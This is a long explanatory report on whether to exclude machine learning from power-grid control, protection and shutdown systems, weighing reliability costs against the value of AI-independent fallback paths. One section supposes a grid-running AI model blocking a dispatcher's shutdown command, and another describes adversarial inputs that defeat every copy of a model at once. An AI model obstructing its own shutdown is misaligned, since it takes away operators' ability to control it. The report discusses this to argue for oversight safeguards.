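# The reliability costs of excluding AI from infrastructure control and protection

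## What control and protection systems do, and what excluding AI from them means

Power grids, waterworks, chemical plants and other infrastructure depend on two kinds of automatic system. Control systems adjust equipment to keep a process running as intended, for example by raising a generator's output when demand rises. Protection systems disconnect or stop equipment when they detect a dangerous condition, such as a short circuit or a turbine that spins too fast. Engineers have traditionally built both from conventional logic, meaning rules and thresholds that they set explicitly in software, electronics or mechanical devices. Machine learning (ML) software instead gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data. Operators already use ML to forecast demand and spot failing machines, and some controllers now run small trained models.

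Some proposals would keep ML out of some or all control and protection systems, so that people can shut equipment down without relying on AI. Critics answer that this would give up better forecasts, faster fault detection and steadier operation, and that an unreliable grid is itself a danger to the public. "AI in critical infrastructure" is too broad a category to judge as a whole. Banning ML from a power station's emergency stop would have very different drawbacks from banning it from next-day demand forecasts, and an argument for one ban may not support the other.

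### From the forecast to the emergency stop

A hypothetical town has a gas-fired power station at its edge and a large charging site for electric vehicles. Several days before a hot weekday, the grid operator forecasts the town's demand and the output of nearby solar farms, then revises those forecasts until a few minutes before the time they cover. The forecasts don't move any equipment by themselves, but they matter because many power stations need hours to start, so someone has to choose the day before which ones to warm up.

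Dispatch turns the forecast into instructions for generators. The software usually solves an optimisation problem to find the outputs g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on that cost the least in total while meeting the forecast demand D and keeping every power line within its rating. This is conventional logic, however long the calculation, because engineers wrote down the objective and every constraint. But D may well come from an ML model, and an error in D passes straight into the instructions.

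Many grid operators issue new dispatch instructions about every five minutes. Suppose that between instructions a large power station elsewhere fails and the grid loses 5 percent of its generation at once. The remaining generators now supply less power than customers draw, so they slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz (50 in most of the world outside the Americas). If the spinning machines store enough energy to supply full output for four seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 4), or about 0.4 hertz per second. At that rate it would be half a hertz low in a little over a second, so automatic control has to act well before a dispatcher could read the alarm. At the town's gas-fired power station, a governor, which regulates the turbine's speed, opens the fuel valve, while a voltage regulator adjusts the generator's magnetic field to hold the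 voltage steady.

Later that evening a branch falls across the line between the station and the town. A short circuit can draw many times the normal current, enough to melt conductors and start fires. A protective relay measures current and voltage, compares them with its settings, and signals a circuit breaker to open. On high-voltage lines the relay and breaker together typically clear a fault in less than a tenth of a second.

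With the line open, the gas-fired power station cannot deliver its power, and its turbine speeds up. The governor should cut the fuel. If the governor fails, an emergency shutdown system closes the fuel valves once the turbine passes a fixed speed, commonly about 10 percent above normal. An operator can also trip the unit by hand. Chemical plants have a similar safeguard called a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when the ordinary controls fail to keep it within safe limits.

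### Missed trips and false trips

A protection system can fail to operate when there is a fault (a missed trip) or operate when there is no fault (a false trip). Protection engineers call the ability to avoid missed trips "dependability" and the ability to avoid false trips "security". Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity.

The line that feeds the charging site shows how both missed trips and false trips happen. Its load reaches 500 amperes on a busy evening, so an engineer sets the relay to trip at 600. One night a wire breaks and lands on dry ground, which conducts poorly, so only 40 extra amperes flow through it. The total stays far below 600, so the relay doesn't trip and a live wire is left lying in the street. On another evening, power returns after an outage and every air conditioner and charger starts at once. The load jumps to 700 amperes for a minute, and the relay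 disconnects a healthy line, causing a second blackout for the same customers. A lower setting would catch more broken wires but cause more needless blackouts, and a higher setting would do the reverse.

Adding relays changes the trade-off between missed faults and false trips. Suppose that one relay misses 1 in 100 faults and also trips in 1 of every 100 harmless disturbances. If two such relays are wired so that either can open the breaker, a fault persists only when both miss it, which happens once in 10,000 faults, but false trips roughly double to 2 in 100 disturbances. If both relays must agree, false trips fall to 1 in 10,000, but missed faults roughly double to 2 in 100. Three relays with a two-out-of-three vote reduce both error rates to about 3 in 10,000. These figures hold only if the relays fail independently. When one cause disables several safeguards at once, such as the same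 wrong setting in all three relays, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and the extra relays help little.

Claims that a technique "improves protection" therefore need scrutiny, because a detector that catches more broken wires may also cause more needless blackouts. Most people would accept that trade-off in a dry forest, where a broken wire can start a fire. It is harder to judge on a heavily loaded grid, where each needless disconnection pushes current onto neighbouring lines.

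### Three widths of exclusion

A rule against ML needs a workable definition of ML. The relay with the 600-ampere setting is plainly conventional, because anyone can read the number and a technician can test the device at 599 and 601 amperes. A learned fault detector would be trained on thousands of recorded or simulated examples to estimate the probability of a fault from samples of the current's waveform. It might recognise the broken wire from the shape of the waveform even though the current is small, but nobody could tell from a single setting where it stops working.

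Conventional logic can be complex, though. Tim Roxey, a former security chief of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and a working group of equipment suppliers describe an example from nuclear power in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Plants replaced the circuit boards in some safety systems with small software-based controllers. The new code was well over the 20,000 lines that some engineers regard as the limit for proving mathematically that software does only what its designers intended. In many filings with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applicants discussed using performance tests instead of such proof. Excluding ML would not remove that kind of uncertainty.

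"AI" is the wrong term for defining what to exclude, because a ban on AI in the broad sense would outlaw much of the conventional equipment it was supposed to preserve. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with seven partner agencies. Operational technology is the programmable equipment that monitors or runs physical processes. Although the guidance concentrates on machine learning, its definition of AI also includes some safety instrumented systems and even ladder logic, the step-by-step programs of ordinary industrial controllers.

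An exclusion of ML can have one of three scopes. A shutdown-only exclusion keeps ML out of protection and emergency shutdown but allows it elsewhere. A control exclusion also keeps ML from controlling equipment during normal operation, but lets it produce forecasts and advise people. A whole-chain exclusion keeps ML out of anything that influences control, including forecasts used in dispatch.

| Layer | Typical time scale | Shutdown-only exclusion | Control exclusion | Whole-chain exclusion |
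|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Days to minutes ahead | ML allowed | ML allowed | No ML if the forecast feeds dispatch |
| Dispatch | A day ahead to about five minutes | ML allowed | ML may advise but not issue instructions | No ML |
| Voltage and frequency control | Seconds | ML allowed | No ML | No ML |
| Protective relay | Milliseconds | No ML | No ML | No ML |
| Emergency shutdown | Milliseconds to seconds, or by hand | No ML | No ML | No ML |

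The boundary between the control exclusion and the whole-chain exclusion is the hardest to enforce, because advice can determine what a machine does almost as much as a command can. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* illustrates this with a fictional operator named Jim, who manages small energy sources and flexible loads on a distribution grid. An AI assistant, relying on a day-ahead ML forecast, advises him how much power a vehicle-charging station may draw, and he sets the limit accordingly. The forecast is wrong, so the chargers overload the line and it disconnects from the grid. Jim then turns the chargers down by hand while a colleague reroutes power to restore supply.

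A person made the decision in that story, so a control exclusion would have permitted every step. Only a whole-chain exclusion would have kept the faulty forecast from affecting the charging limit. Roxey and the suppliers suggest a much cheaper remedy, checking the limit in software against live measurements from the line. The story is invented, so it cannot show how often such errors occur, but it does show that having a person approve each action offers little protection when that person's only evidence is the model's own output.

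An exclusion also differs from an AI-independent path, which is a chain of sensors, logic, communications, power and switches that can do its job without any working ML component and that no ML component can block. A utility could comply with a shutdown-only exclusion and still lack such a path if its relay contained only conventional logic but received its measurements through a device that cleans the signal with a trained model. A utility could also keep the path while breaking the exclusion, by running a fully conventional relay on its own sensors and wiring and adding a learned detector beside it that can open the breaker but can never hold it closed. People who want the path therefore do not necessarily need the exclusion, and much of the disagreement about costs depends on which of the two they are asking for.

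### What authorities ask of operators

CISA and ASD's ACSC issued their guidance on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its strongest statement is that AI such as large language models (LLMs), the kind of ML behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because these models can produce plausible but false information. In the table's terms, the agencies are advising a shutdown-only exclusion for one family of models.

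The agencies are more permissive about normal control. They ask operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that trouble in such systems can escalate before operators notice. They want failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for switching to non-AI systems when the model's output falls below safety or performance limits. They also advise operators to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system, keep up their manual skills, and specify with vendors the conditions under which they can switch AI features off. The agencies advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need.

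The effect of asking for a human in the loop depends on how fast each layer acts. A dispatcher can review a proposed schedule that takes effect in an hour, but nobody can review a governor's response when frequency is falling by 0.4 hertz per second. A strict requirement for human approval would effectively ban ML control at that speed. The agencies ask operators only to "limit" such control, which leaves room for fast automatic systems, but they do not specify how much.

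CISA and ASD's ACSC also note that some modern local controllers, at the lowest levels of the plant, already run small pre-trained ML models for anomaly detection, load balancing and "maintaining a known safe state". The last use comes close to a protection function. The agencies expect that operators with more mature processes may move their software safety thresholds from fixed settings towards the detection of unusual patterns. A supporter of a shutdown-only exclusion would object to both the safe-state models and this change in thresholds. The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law. But they warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure operators have to satisfy, so existing law may keep some ML out without naming it.

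Montana's legislature briefly considered requiring a way to return AI-controlled infrastructure to human control. In January 2025, Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Its main purpose was to protect the private use of computers from state restrictions, but Section 4 dealt with critical infrastructure under full or partial AI control. It required the deployer to be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer also had to adopt, test and annually review a plan for running the facility without the AI system, and consider, as appropriate, what disruption a full shutdown might cause. These provisions did not exclude ML. They came closer to requiring an AI-independent path, but set no conditions on the sensors, communications or power supplies that the fallback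 could share with the AI.

An amendment that Zolnikov himself requested in the Montana Legislature replaced these duties with a single obligation to write a risk management policy. The bill passed the Senate on 1 March and the House on 28 March, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which still lists the bill under a title about shutdowns. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), the deployer must develop the policy "after deploying the system", and the policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised risk framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the obligation.

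The enacted duty also reaches fewer systems than the original one. It applies only to "critical" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that the Act never defines a consequential decision and exempts many routine tasks. The exemptions include systems intended for "a narrow procedural task". A utility could plausibly argue that a learned voltage controller performs such a task, although no court appears to have ruled on the question.

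A second change may matter more in the long run. Under the Act, the state and its local governments may restrict the lawful use of computing only where the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. One example of such an interest in the bill as introduced was ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The Montana Legislature replaced that example in the enacted version with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so a county could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but it could not cite shutdown as a listed example.

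Equipment suppliers have proposed their own limits on AI. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, by Roxey and his working group, sets out "bright-line criteria" that separate generative AI, such as large language models, from other machine learning and sort applications by the harm a malfunction could do. The most critical tier contains safety-related systems at nuclear plants and grid systems whose misoperation could cause cascading outages. In this tier and the middle one, generative AI may guide an operator, but a person must make the decision. Generative AI may take limited actions by itself only in the least critical tier.

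The criteria are more permissive for other ML. Even in the most critical tier, it may act in the operator's place, and the group's table of permitted uses includes advanced safety instrumented systems, provided engineers can test the software and subject it to simulated attacks. A learned voltage controller and a trained fault detector could both qualify. The bright line is therefore much narrower than even a shutdown-only exclusion. However, the group is not wholly consistent, because it also writes that regulators should restrict AI that affects grid balancing or nuclear safety-related functions, without limiting this to generative models.

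The group draws the line there because, it argues, ML can be deterministic and therefore testable, while generative AI is not. This distinction is weaker than it looks. A trained model with fixed parameters returns the same output for the same input, but an LLM can come close to that once its operators turn off the random element in its answers. Repeatability also doesn't show how a model will respond to untested inputs. The group adds that ML can keep learning in use, in which case earlier tests were run on a different model. It also offers little evidence that ML already trips nuclear plants safely. It cites the software-based controllers that replaced the old circuit boards, but its account does not show that anyone trained them on data. Suppliers have a commercial interest here, as most of them already sell AI products for industrial control. The briefing does not state an official position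 of the International Society of Automation, which hosted the work.

Lawmakers in 2026 have mostly pursued human oversight. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, Senate Bill 833, covered state agencies that run critical infrastructure. It would have required a person to approve any action an AI system proposed, with some exceptions (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). The Senate passed it by 37 votes to none, but the Assembly held it up (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). As first written, his second attempt, Senate Bill 1011, would have limited how electricity and gas utilities use automated decision systems and let qualified staff override them (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce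 Protection Act*, 2026).

By May, an amended version of that bill would have required the state's utilities regulator to set standards for AI models and allowed it to prohibit a particular model after an adverse finding, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis (2026). This is the closest the California proposals come to an exclusion, and it would apply case by case rather than by layer. In late August, GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed neither house.

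The European Union's forthcoming binding rules regulate ML in infrastructure but do not exclude it. Its AI Act treats most operational AI in energy management as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update For Energy* (2026), and so imposes duties such as human oversight and technical robustness. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement, then still subject to formal adoption, to postpone those duties until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has started work on a voluntary profile for AI in critical infrastructure. Congress has several AI bills before it, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes their scope and timing as uncertain.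 One of them, covered in Varona's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems shut down.

No binding exclusion adopted in 2026, of any of the three widths, has turned up in US legislation or general news coverage. Technical codes in other countries and individual utilities' internal rules may well be stricter, but they rarely make the news.

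## The case that excluding AI makes infrastructure less reliable

The main argument against exclusion is that it will cause some power outages that machine learning (ML) would have prevented. Power grids are becoming harder to operate, fixed rules and human operators already make mistakes on them, and ML does some of the work better. Grid operators, a US national laboratory, the North American reliability regulator and equipment suppliers each defend parts of this argument, but they differ on how much freedom ML should have.

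### A harder grid and fallible operators

Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a disturbance depends on their software. Inverters lack the stored energy of a heavy spinning turbine, so frequency can fall faster when a power station fails. They can also stop supplying power at the same time. During the Blue Cut fire in August 2016, faults on power lines in southern California interrupted 1,200 megawatts of solar generation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. In its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC suggested that planners could train AI to estimate the likelihood of such faults.

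Supply also depends more on the weather. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's load and some 1,250 generating units, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that traditional methods rely heavily on historical data and linear models, which fail to capture the patterns of a grid with so much wind and solar power. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory assessment of transmission and distribution, points out that demand is changing too. A data centre's consumption follows its computing work, which has little to do with temperature or time of day.

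All this gives control-room staff more to watch. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems ML could ease. NERC also expects a shortage of skilled workers, and argues that AI tools would let less experienced operators do a senior operator's tasks.

Conventional methods already have documented failures. ERCOT uses a rule-based model to check its real-time market for errors. Most of the pricing anomalies come from incorrect input data in the dispatch program, and some could go undetected for more than six months. The same program also sets how much generators should produce, although ERCOT presents the anomalies as a market problem.

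A storm in 2022 exposed a different weakness at PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect some customers because further failures might have set off cascading outages. PJM's tools and procedures suit the typical case, in which one possible failure would overload one part of the grid, but that day its operators faced 16 transmission outages, 10 possible further failures and several limits at once.

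The evidence that ML would do better is more mixed. ERCOT is developing a tool that looks for anomalies in both dispatch inputs and prices, and early results indicate that it finds their causes faster than the rule-based check. Stewart and colleagues write that ML models now often outperform classical statistical ones at forecasting. They also cite a report that an AI system at the utility Entergy Louisiana prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes. The system predicts from smart-meter data which neighbourhood transformers are close to failure, so crews can replace them first.

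The Entergy figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows which of the replaced transformers would have failed, and some might have lasted for years. The report also credits part of the gain to automatically rerouting power and isolating problems, which utilities can do with conventional switching logic. The figure comes from a trade publication, and Stewart and colleagues don't estimate how many outages a simpler method would have prevented. The figure is reasonable evidence for monitoring transformers, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on ML.

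### Supporters of AI who still want an override

Suppliers make the boldest claims. GE Vernova's *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* says that new conditions have "overwhelmed traditional grid management practices" and calls AI and ML the way of the future for grids. The company sells grid-management software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Utilities also appear to be becoming more open to AI. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told Utility Dive that executives who were sceptical even five years ago now use AI in innovative projects.

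These are arguments for adopting AI, and someone could accept them and still want ML kept out of emergency shutdown. Montana's Right to Compute Act limits restrictions, but mainly to protect private computing rather than grid reliability.

NERC has become more cautious over time. In its April 2024 comments, it suggested that AI could help with voltage control, frequency control and restoration after an outage. It also proposed using AI to adapt protection settings to changing conditions without human intervention, which even a shutdown-only exclusion would probably forbid. But NERC called these views preliminary, and according to a footnote, its list of uses drew on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information. In its November 2024 white paper, NERC accepts that ML is already used in real-time operations and that this cannot be undone, but it wants the human operator to have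 the final say.

Stewart and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They argue that doing without AI "is not a neutral or risk-free decision", since it brings operational and safety risks of its own. But they also want every AI system to have a manual override, and no single AI agent to have sole responsibility for a critical function. When a model has low confidence or its output leaves the expected range, they want control to return to people or to a conservative rule-based backup. Their position is much closer to keeping an AI-independent path than to letting ML operate without restrictions.

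### Idaho National Laboratory's ratings

Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of AI going wrong in various grid uses. They considered ten kinds of attack or failure, such as false sensor data and corrupted training data, and asked how each could affect safety, the size and length of outages, equipment, costs and customers' trust. They then used the same criteria to rate the consequences of having no AI in a smaller set of uses. Three uses can be compared directly, though the two ratings of fault finding cover slightly different tasks.

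| Use | If the AI goes wrong | If there is no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Detecting and locating faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Stewart and colleagues also rated the lack of AI in outage management as moderate. All the ratings are qualitative judgements, and they warn that a use rated moderate in one system could deserve a high rating in another. The ratings describe how bad a failure could be, not how often it would happen, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give a net benefit.

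The team's ratings still give some indication of where an exclusion would hurt. A control exclusion would mostly affect autonomous control, where the team considered a failure of AI more serious than its absence. This category includes automatic changes to protection settings, so a shutdown-only exclusion would also cover part of it. The case against exclusion looks stronger for fault finding, where the team expects the absence of AI to mean larger outages, slower restoration and later detection of hazards such as fallen lines in wildfire country. Much of this work happens after a relay has opened the breaker, when crews need to know where to dig or climb. A shutdown-only exclusion would still allow that use, but it would stop a learned detector from disconnecting a fallen line.

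A bigger weakness is that Stewart and colleagues mostly compare AI with "purely manual processes" and overworked operators when explaining what utilities lose without it. Utilities can also install faster relays, more sensors, automatic switches and better optimisation software, none of which needs a trained model. Where conventional automation could do part of the job, a comparison with manual work overstates what utilities lose by excluding AI.

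### Why useful models stay out of service

Grid operators often fail to use ML even when no rule prevents it, which also complicates the argument. In 2019 PJM formed a team of volunteers to explore ML alongside their regular jobs. The team tried to improve the forecast of net interchange, the power that PJM exchanges with neighbouring grids. XGBoost, an ML method that combines many small decision trees, performed exceptionally well for certain connections, and PJM planned to put it into production. But nobody had time to evaluate and maintain the model, so PJM ended the project, as Walter and colleagues report.

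Other PJM projects ended because their results had little practical use. One project could show a storm moving across the grid as a trail of unusual readings, but gave operators no guidance on how to respond. Another tried to identify which outage requests involved switching on new equipment. The best model offered a good balance between missed cases and false alarms, but companies worded their requests differently and preparing the text took too much work, so PJM left the task to people.

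Models also need maintenance after deployment. PJM's weekday peak demand fell by 10.4 percent on average between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used electricity. A model fitted to earlier years can become inaccurate in such conditions, and Walter and colleagues note that when accuracy declines gradually, it is hard to know when to retrain the model or switch to a backup. Conventional rules can also become outdated, but an estimate of what ML would save should include the months when the model is out of date or out of service.

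ERCOT reports similar obstacles in Texas. It uses ML largely for forecasting, including how much energy batteries hold, and for identifying market anomalies. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and few of its staff are trained to develop ML applications. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what models do. Cybersecurity standards also restrict its use of cloud computing. A contributor to Energy Central, a site for utility professionals, observes that those standards contain nothing for or against AI, since nearly all of them predate generative AI, but that utilities still cannot use it wherever they like.

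These obstacles reduce the immediate harm an exclusion does to reliability, since banning a model that nobody has the staff to run causes no additional outages. But PJM has begun training its workforce in data analysis and ERCOT is working on its data, so a permanent ban could harm reliability more in ten years than it would today.

### The best permitted alternative

To measure how much an exclusion reduces reliability, one has to compare ML with the best alternative the rule still allows. Comparing ML with the equipment installed today mixes the gain from modernising with the additional gain from ML.

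In an example with invented numbers, a utility's present equipment misses 10 of every 100 faults. A learned detector would miss 2, and better conventional equipment would miss 4, with the same number of false trips in each case. Switching to the learned detector would prevent 8 missed faults. If AI is excluded, the utility can still buy the better conventional equipment and prevent 6, so the exclusion results in 2 more missed faults per 100.

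PJM's response to the 2022 storm shows how to apply this to a real proposal. Researchers developed a method to decide which customers to disconnect when several parts of the grid are overloaded. One part optimises how much load to cut to relieve all the overloads together. The other uses ML to group local distribution lines and generate alternative sets of lines to disconnect. Walter and colleagues report successful tests, but an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out. By their description, only the second part involves ML, so even a whole-chain exclusion would allow the optimisation. A control exclusion would allow both parts as long as a person decided what to disconnect. Either rule would therefore reduce reliability by less than the full difference between the new method and PJM's old procedures.

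ERCOT's anomaly tool combines ML with two standard statistical tests for values unusually far from the rest, so it is also unclear how much the ML adds. Comparing the tool with the old rule-based check cannot separate the effect of ML from that of the statistical tests. ERCOT would need to run those tests alone on the same data and count the errors they miss.

A narrower exclusion reduces reliability less because it permits better alternatives. Under a shutdown-only exclusion, the utility in the example could put a learned detector beside its conventional relay and have it alert a dispatcher. The dispatcher would respond too slowly to clear a short circuit, but the alert could help with a broken wire that lies in the street for an hour. Under a whole-chain exclusion, even the alert might be forbidden if dispatchers acted on it.

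Opponents of exclusion reasonably reply that an alternative to ML counts only if the utility can afford it and get it in time. Suppose a utility has 100 faults a year, ML is available immediately, and the better conventional equipment takes five years to arrive. Excluding ML then causes 8 extra missed faults a year for the first five years and 2 a year after that, or 50 over a decade. The total would be 20 if the equipment were available immediately and 80 if it never arrived.

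However, the same standard has to apply to ML. If the learned detector needs three years of data collection, staff training and testing, excluding it does not reduce reliability in those years, and the ten-year total of 50 falls to 26. Such delays are plausible. Stewart and colleagues estimate that data preparation takes up to 80 percent of the time needed to develop a model, and note that a utility with only a dozen recorded transformer failures may not have enough data of its own to train one. Better data would also improve some conventional systems, since advanced software for managing distribution grids needs accurate grid models.

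The reply is most convincing for small utilities. They tend to buy finished products and often lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to change them. If suppliers build trained models into all their new equipment, a rural cooperative's best permitted alternative may be the equipment it already owns, and the exclusion would cause it to miss the full 8 faults in 100. A rule that applied to the whole market would give suppliers a reason to keep making conventional versions, but the cooperative would still have to wait and pay for them.

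## The case for keeping a control and shutdown path free of AI

The case for keeping a way to run or shut down infrastructure without ML rests on rare events. An AI system might behave so dangerously that people have to switch it off, or a flaw in a widely used model might disable many controllers at once. In either event, whether operators have a working alternative matters more than how many outages ML prevents in a normal year.

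### Switching off a system that helps run the grid

If a powerful AI model in a large data centre started to do serious harm, and its developer could not or would not stop it, the grid operator could cut off the site's electricity. A dispatcher would send a command to a substation, where a local controller would signal a circuit breaker to open. The data centre probably has batteries and diesel generators, so someone would also have to disable those or wait for the fuel to run out.

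The same model might also help to run the grid by advising dispatchers on switching, filtering the alarms they see, or sending commands to substations itself. People trying to shut it down would then depend on it for the information and equipment they need. The model could obstruct a shutdown even without any drive to preserve itself. For example, if its training had penalised disconnecting large customers, it might classify the dispatcher's command as an error and block it.

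Switching the model off could be dangerous even if it did not interfere. If several utilities used the model for dispatch and voltage control, they would all lose those functions at once. Officials might well hesitate to shut down a dangerous system if doing so risked a blackout.

Disconnecting the data centre also disturbs the grid. If the site draws 2 percent of total load, generators are left producing more than customers use, and the frequency rises. With four seconds of stored energy, as in the earlier example of a failed power station, it would rise at 60 × 0.02 ÷ (2 × 4), or 0.15 hertz per second, until conventional governors reduced the generators' output. The operator would then need new dispatch instructions to rebalance the grid, and would have none if the model that produced them ran in that data centre.

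This circular dependence comes mainly from large general-purpose models that utilities reach over a network, and from AI agents that can act on many systems. A small fault detector stored in a substation relay, by contrast, keeps working when a distant data centre loses power, and it cannot affect switches elsewhere. The dependence is a strong reason to keep the large models and agents out of switching and dispatch, but a weak reason to ban a demand forecast that runs on the utility's own computers.

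### Stopping without AI and running without AI

People who want to "keep humans in control" of infrastructure may mean that operators can stop equipment without AI, or that they can keep the service running without it. The second is much harder. An emergency stop button wired directly to the fuel valves at a gas-fired power station will shut down the turbine without a forecast, dispatch program or network. Keeping a town supplied means estimating tomorrow's demand, starting enough power stations, holding the voltage steady and restoring lines after faults, perhaps for weeks. That requires conventional software with up-to-date grid data, working communications and staff who know how to use both.

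A rule that excludes ML only from the shutdown path lets operators stop the system without ML, provided that the sensors, wiring and power supply also work without it. The rule doesn't ensure that they can keep the system running. A utility could comply fully while using ML for all its dispatch and voltage control and leaving its older programs unmaintained. If the ML failed, operators could safely shut down every generator but have no way to supply customers.

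The consequences of a shutdown depend on the facility. Many chemical plants can stand idle in a safe state, so the owner mainly loses production. A blackout endangers a grid's customers, because hospitals and water pumps need electricity, and most nuclear reactors need it for cooling even after they shut down. An operator who can stop a grid but not run it afterwards could therefore rarely justify stopping it.

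A control exclusion comes closer to securing both abilities, because conventional controllers would be in daily use. If the ML forecasts were lost, dispatchers could use a cruder estimate, such as last week's demand adjusted for temperature. A utility could also secure both abilities without an exclusion by keeping a conventional version of each essential control function ready to take over. That backup has to be independent of the AI and has to work when needed, and both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

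### When two safeguards fail together

In the earlier example, two relays that each missed 1 fault in 100 together missed only 1 in 10,000, provided they failed independently. The same holds for any two safeguards that each fail on 1 in 100 demands (events that require the safeguard to act).

Suppose instead that 10 percent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures occur on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The other 90 percent are independent, so they coincide on 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands. Both safeguards therefore fail on 0.001081 of demands, or about 1 in 900, which is roughly eleven times as often as if all failures were independent. In general, if each safeguard fails with probability q and a fraction β of its failures is shared, both fail with a probability of about βq + ((1 − β)q)².

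| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail on about |
|---|---|
| None | 1 demand in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 900 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind barely helps if the common cause disables all three, since they still fail together on about 1 demand in 1,000. A different kind of safeguard helps more, even if it is less reliable. One of the original safeguards and a crude conventional device that fails on 5 demands in 100 would both fail on only 1 demand in 2,000, provided they share no causes of failure. This is the best quantitative argument for keeping conventional logic even where ML is more accurate, but it is not a reason to remove ML from the other safeguard.

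Using one trained model in both safeguards pushes the fraction of failures they share towards 100 percent. Identical models give the same output for the same input, so a fault that one misses will usually get past the other. Separate sensors help a little because their readings differ slightly. Buying models from two suppliers may help less than a utility expects if both suppliers trained them on the same recorded faults.

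An intelligent attacker has much the same effect. Loose wires and worn contacts fail more or less at random, but an attacker who finds an input that a model misreads can send it to every copy at once. The attacker can also start the emergency while the safeguards are disabled. A failure rate of 1 in 100 measured in ordinary operation is therefore a poor guide to how the equipment would perform under attack. If the equipment relies on two different mechanisms, the attacker has to defeat both, although a skilled attacker may manage that.

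### Geer's analog option and the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

In *A Rubicon* (2018), the computer security specialist Dan Geer argued that redundancy helps when parts wear out but adds risk against an intelligent opponent, because it copies the vulnerability. He wanted backups that do the same job by different means, and claimed that manual mechanisms almost never share ways of failing, while software mechanisms almost always do. He gave no data for this, and he overstated the reliability of manual operation, since a flood or an epidemic can keep staff away from many sites at once. His point about software has held up better. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, he returned to the danger of dependence in an interview with The Cipher Brief.

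Geer worries that people underestimate how much they depend on software. A person who relies on one system also relies on everything that system needs, and complexity hides those links. When precautions make failures rare, people take this as proof of safety and depend on the software even more. For ML, he sets a stricter rule that nobody should trust a learned algorithm unless people can usefully examine, on demand, why it made a decision. He wants designers to meet that condition before society relies on the algorithm, because going back afterwards will be difficult, if it is possible at all.

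Geer's remedy is to keep a "continuously exercised analog option" alongside the digital one. This is close to an AI-independent path but stricter, because a conventional relay that runs on software might not qualify. He argues that the cost would be modest because society has already paid for the manual mechanisms that still exist, whereas rebuilding them after scrapping them would be unaffordable. He estimates neither cost, and old equipment still needs spare parts and trained staff. It is still plausible that keeping these mechanisms would cost much less than rebuilding them, since a utility can maintain a manual procedure far more easily than it can reinvent one after everyone who knew it has retired.

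Geer endorsed a US Senate bill that tried to put part of this into practice. Its sponsors were responding to a December 2015 cyberattack that cut off electricity to more than 225,000 people in Ukraine by targeting the industrial control systems that connect computers to the grid's switches. Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did, and the attack could well have been worse otherwise, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a later version of the bill.

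Senator Angus King and three colleagues introduced the first version of the bill in June 2016. King's office said the aim was to isolate the grid's most important controls with "retro" technology, including manual procedures. Utility Dive reported that the proposed pilot projects would consider "analog and nondigital control systems". The bill passed as part of the annual defence act for 2020, which the House approved by 377 votes to 48, according to SecurityWeek.

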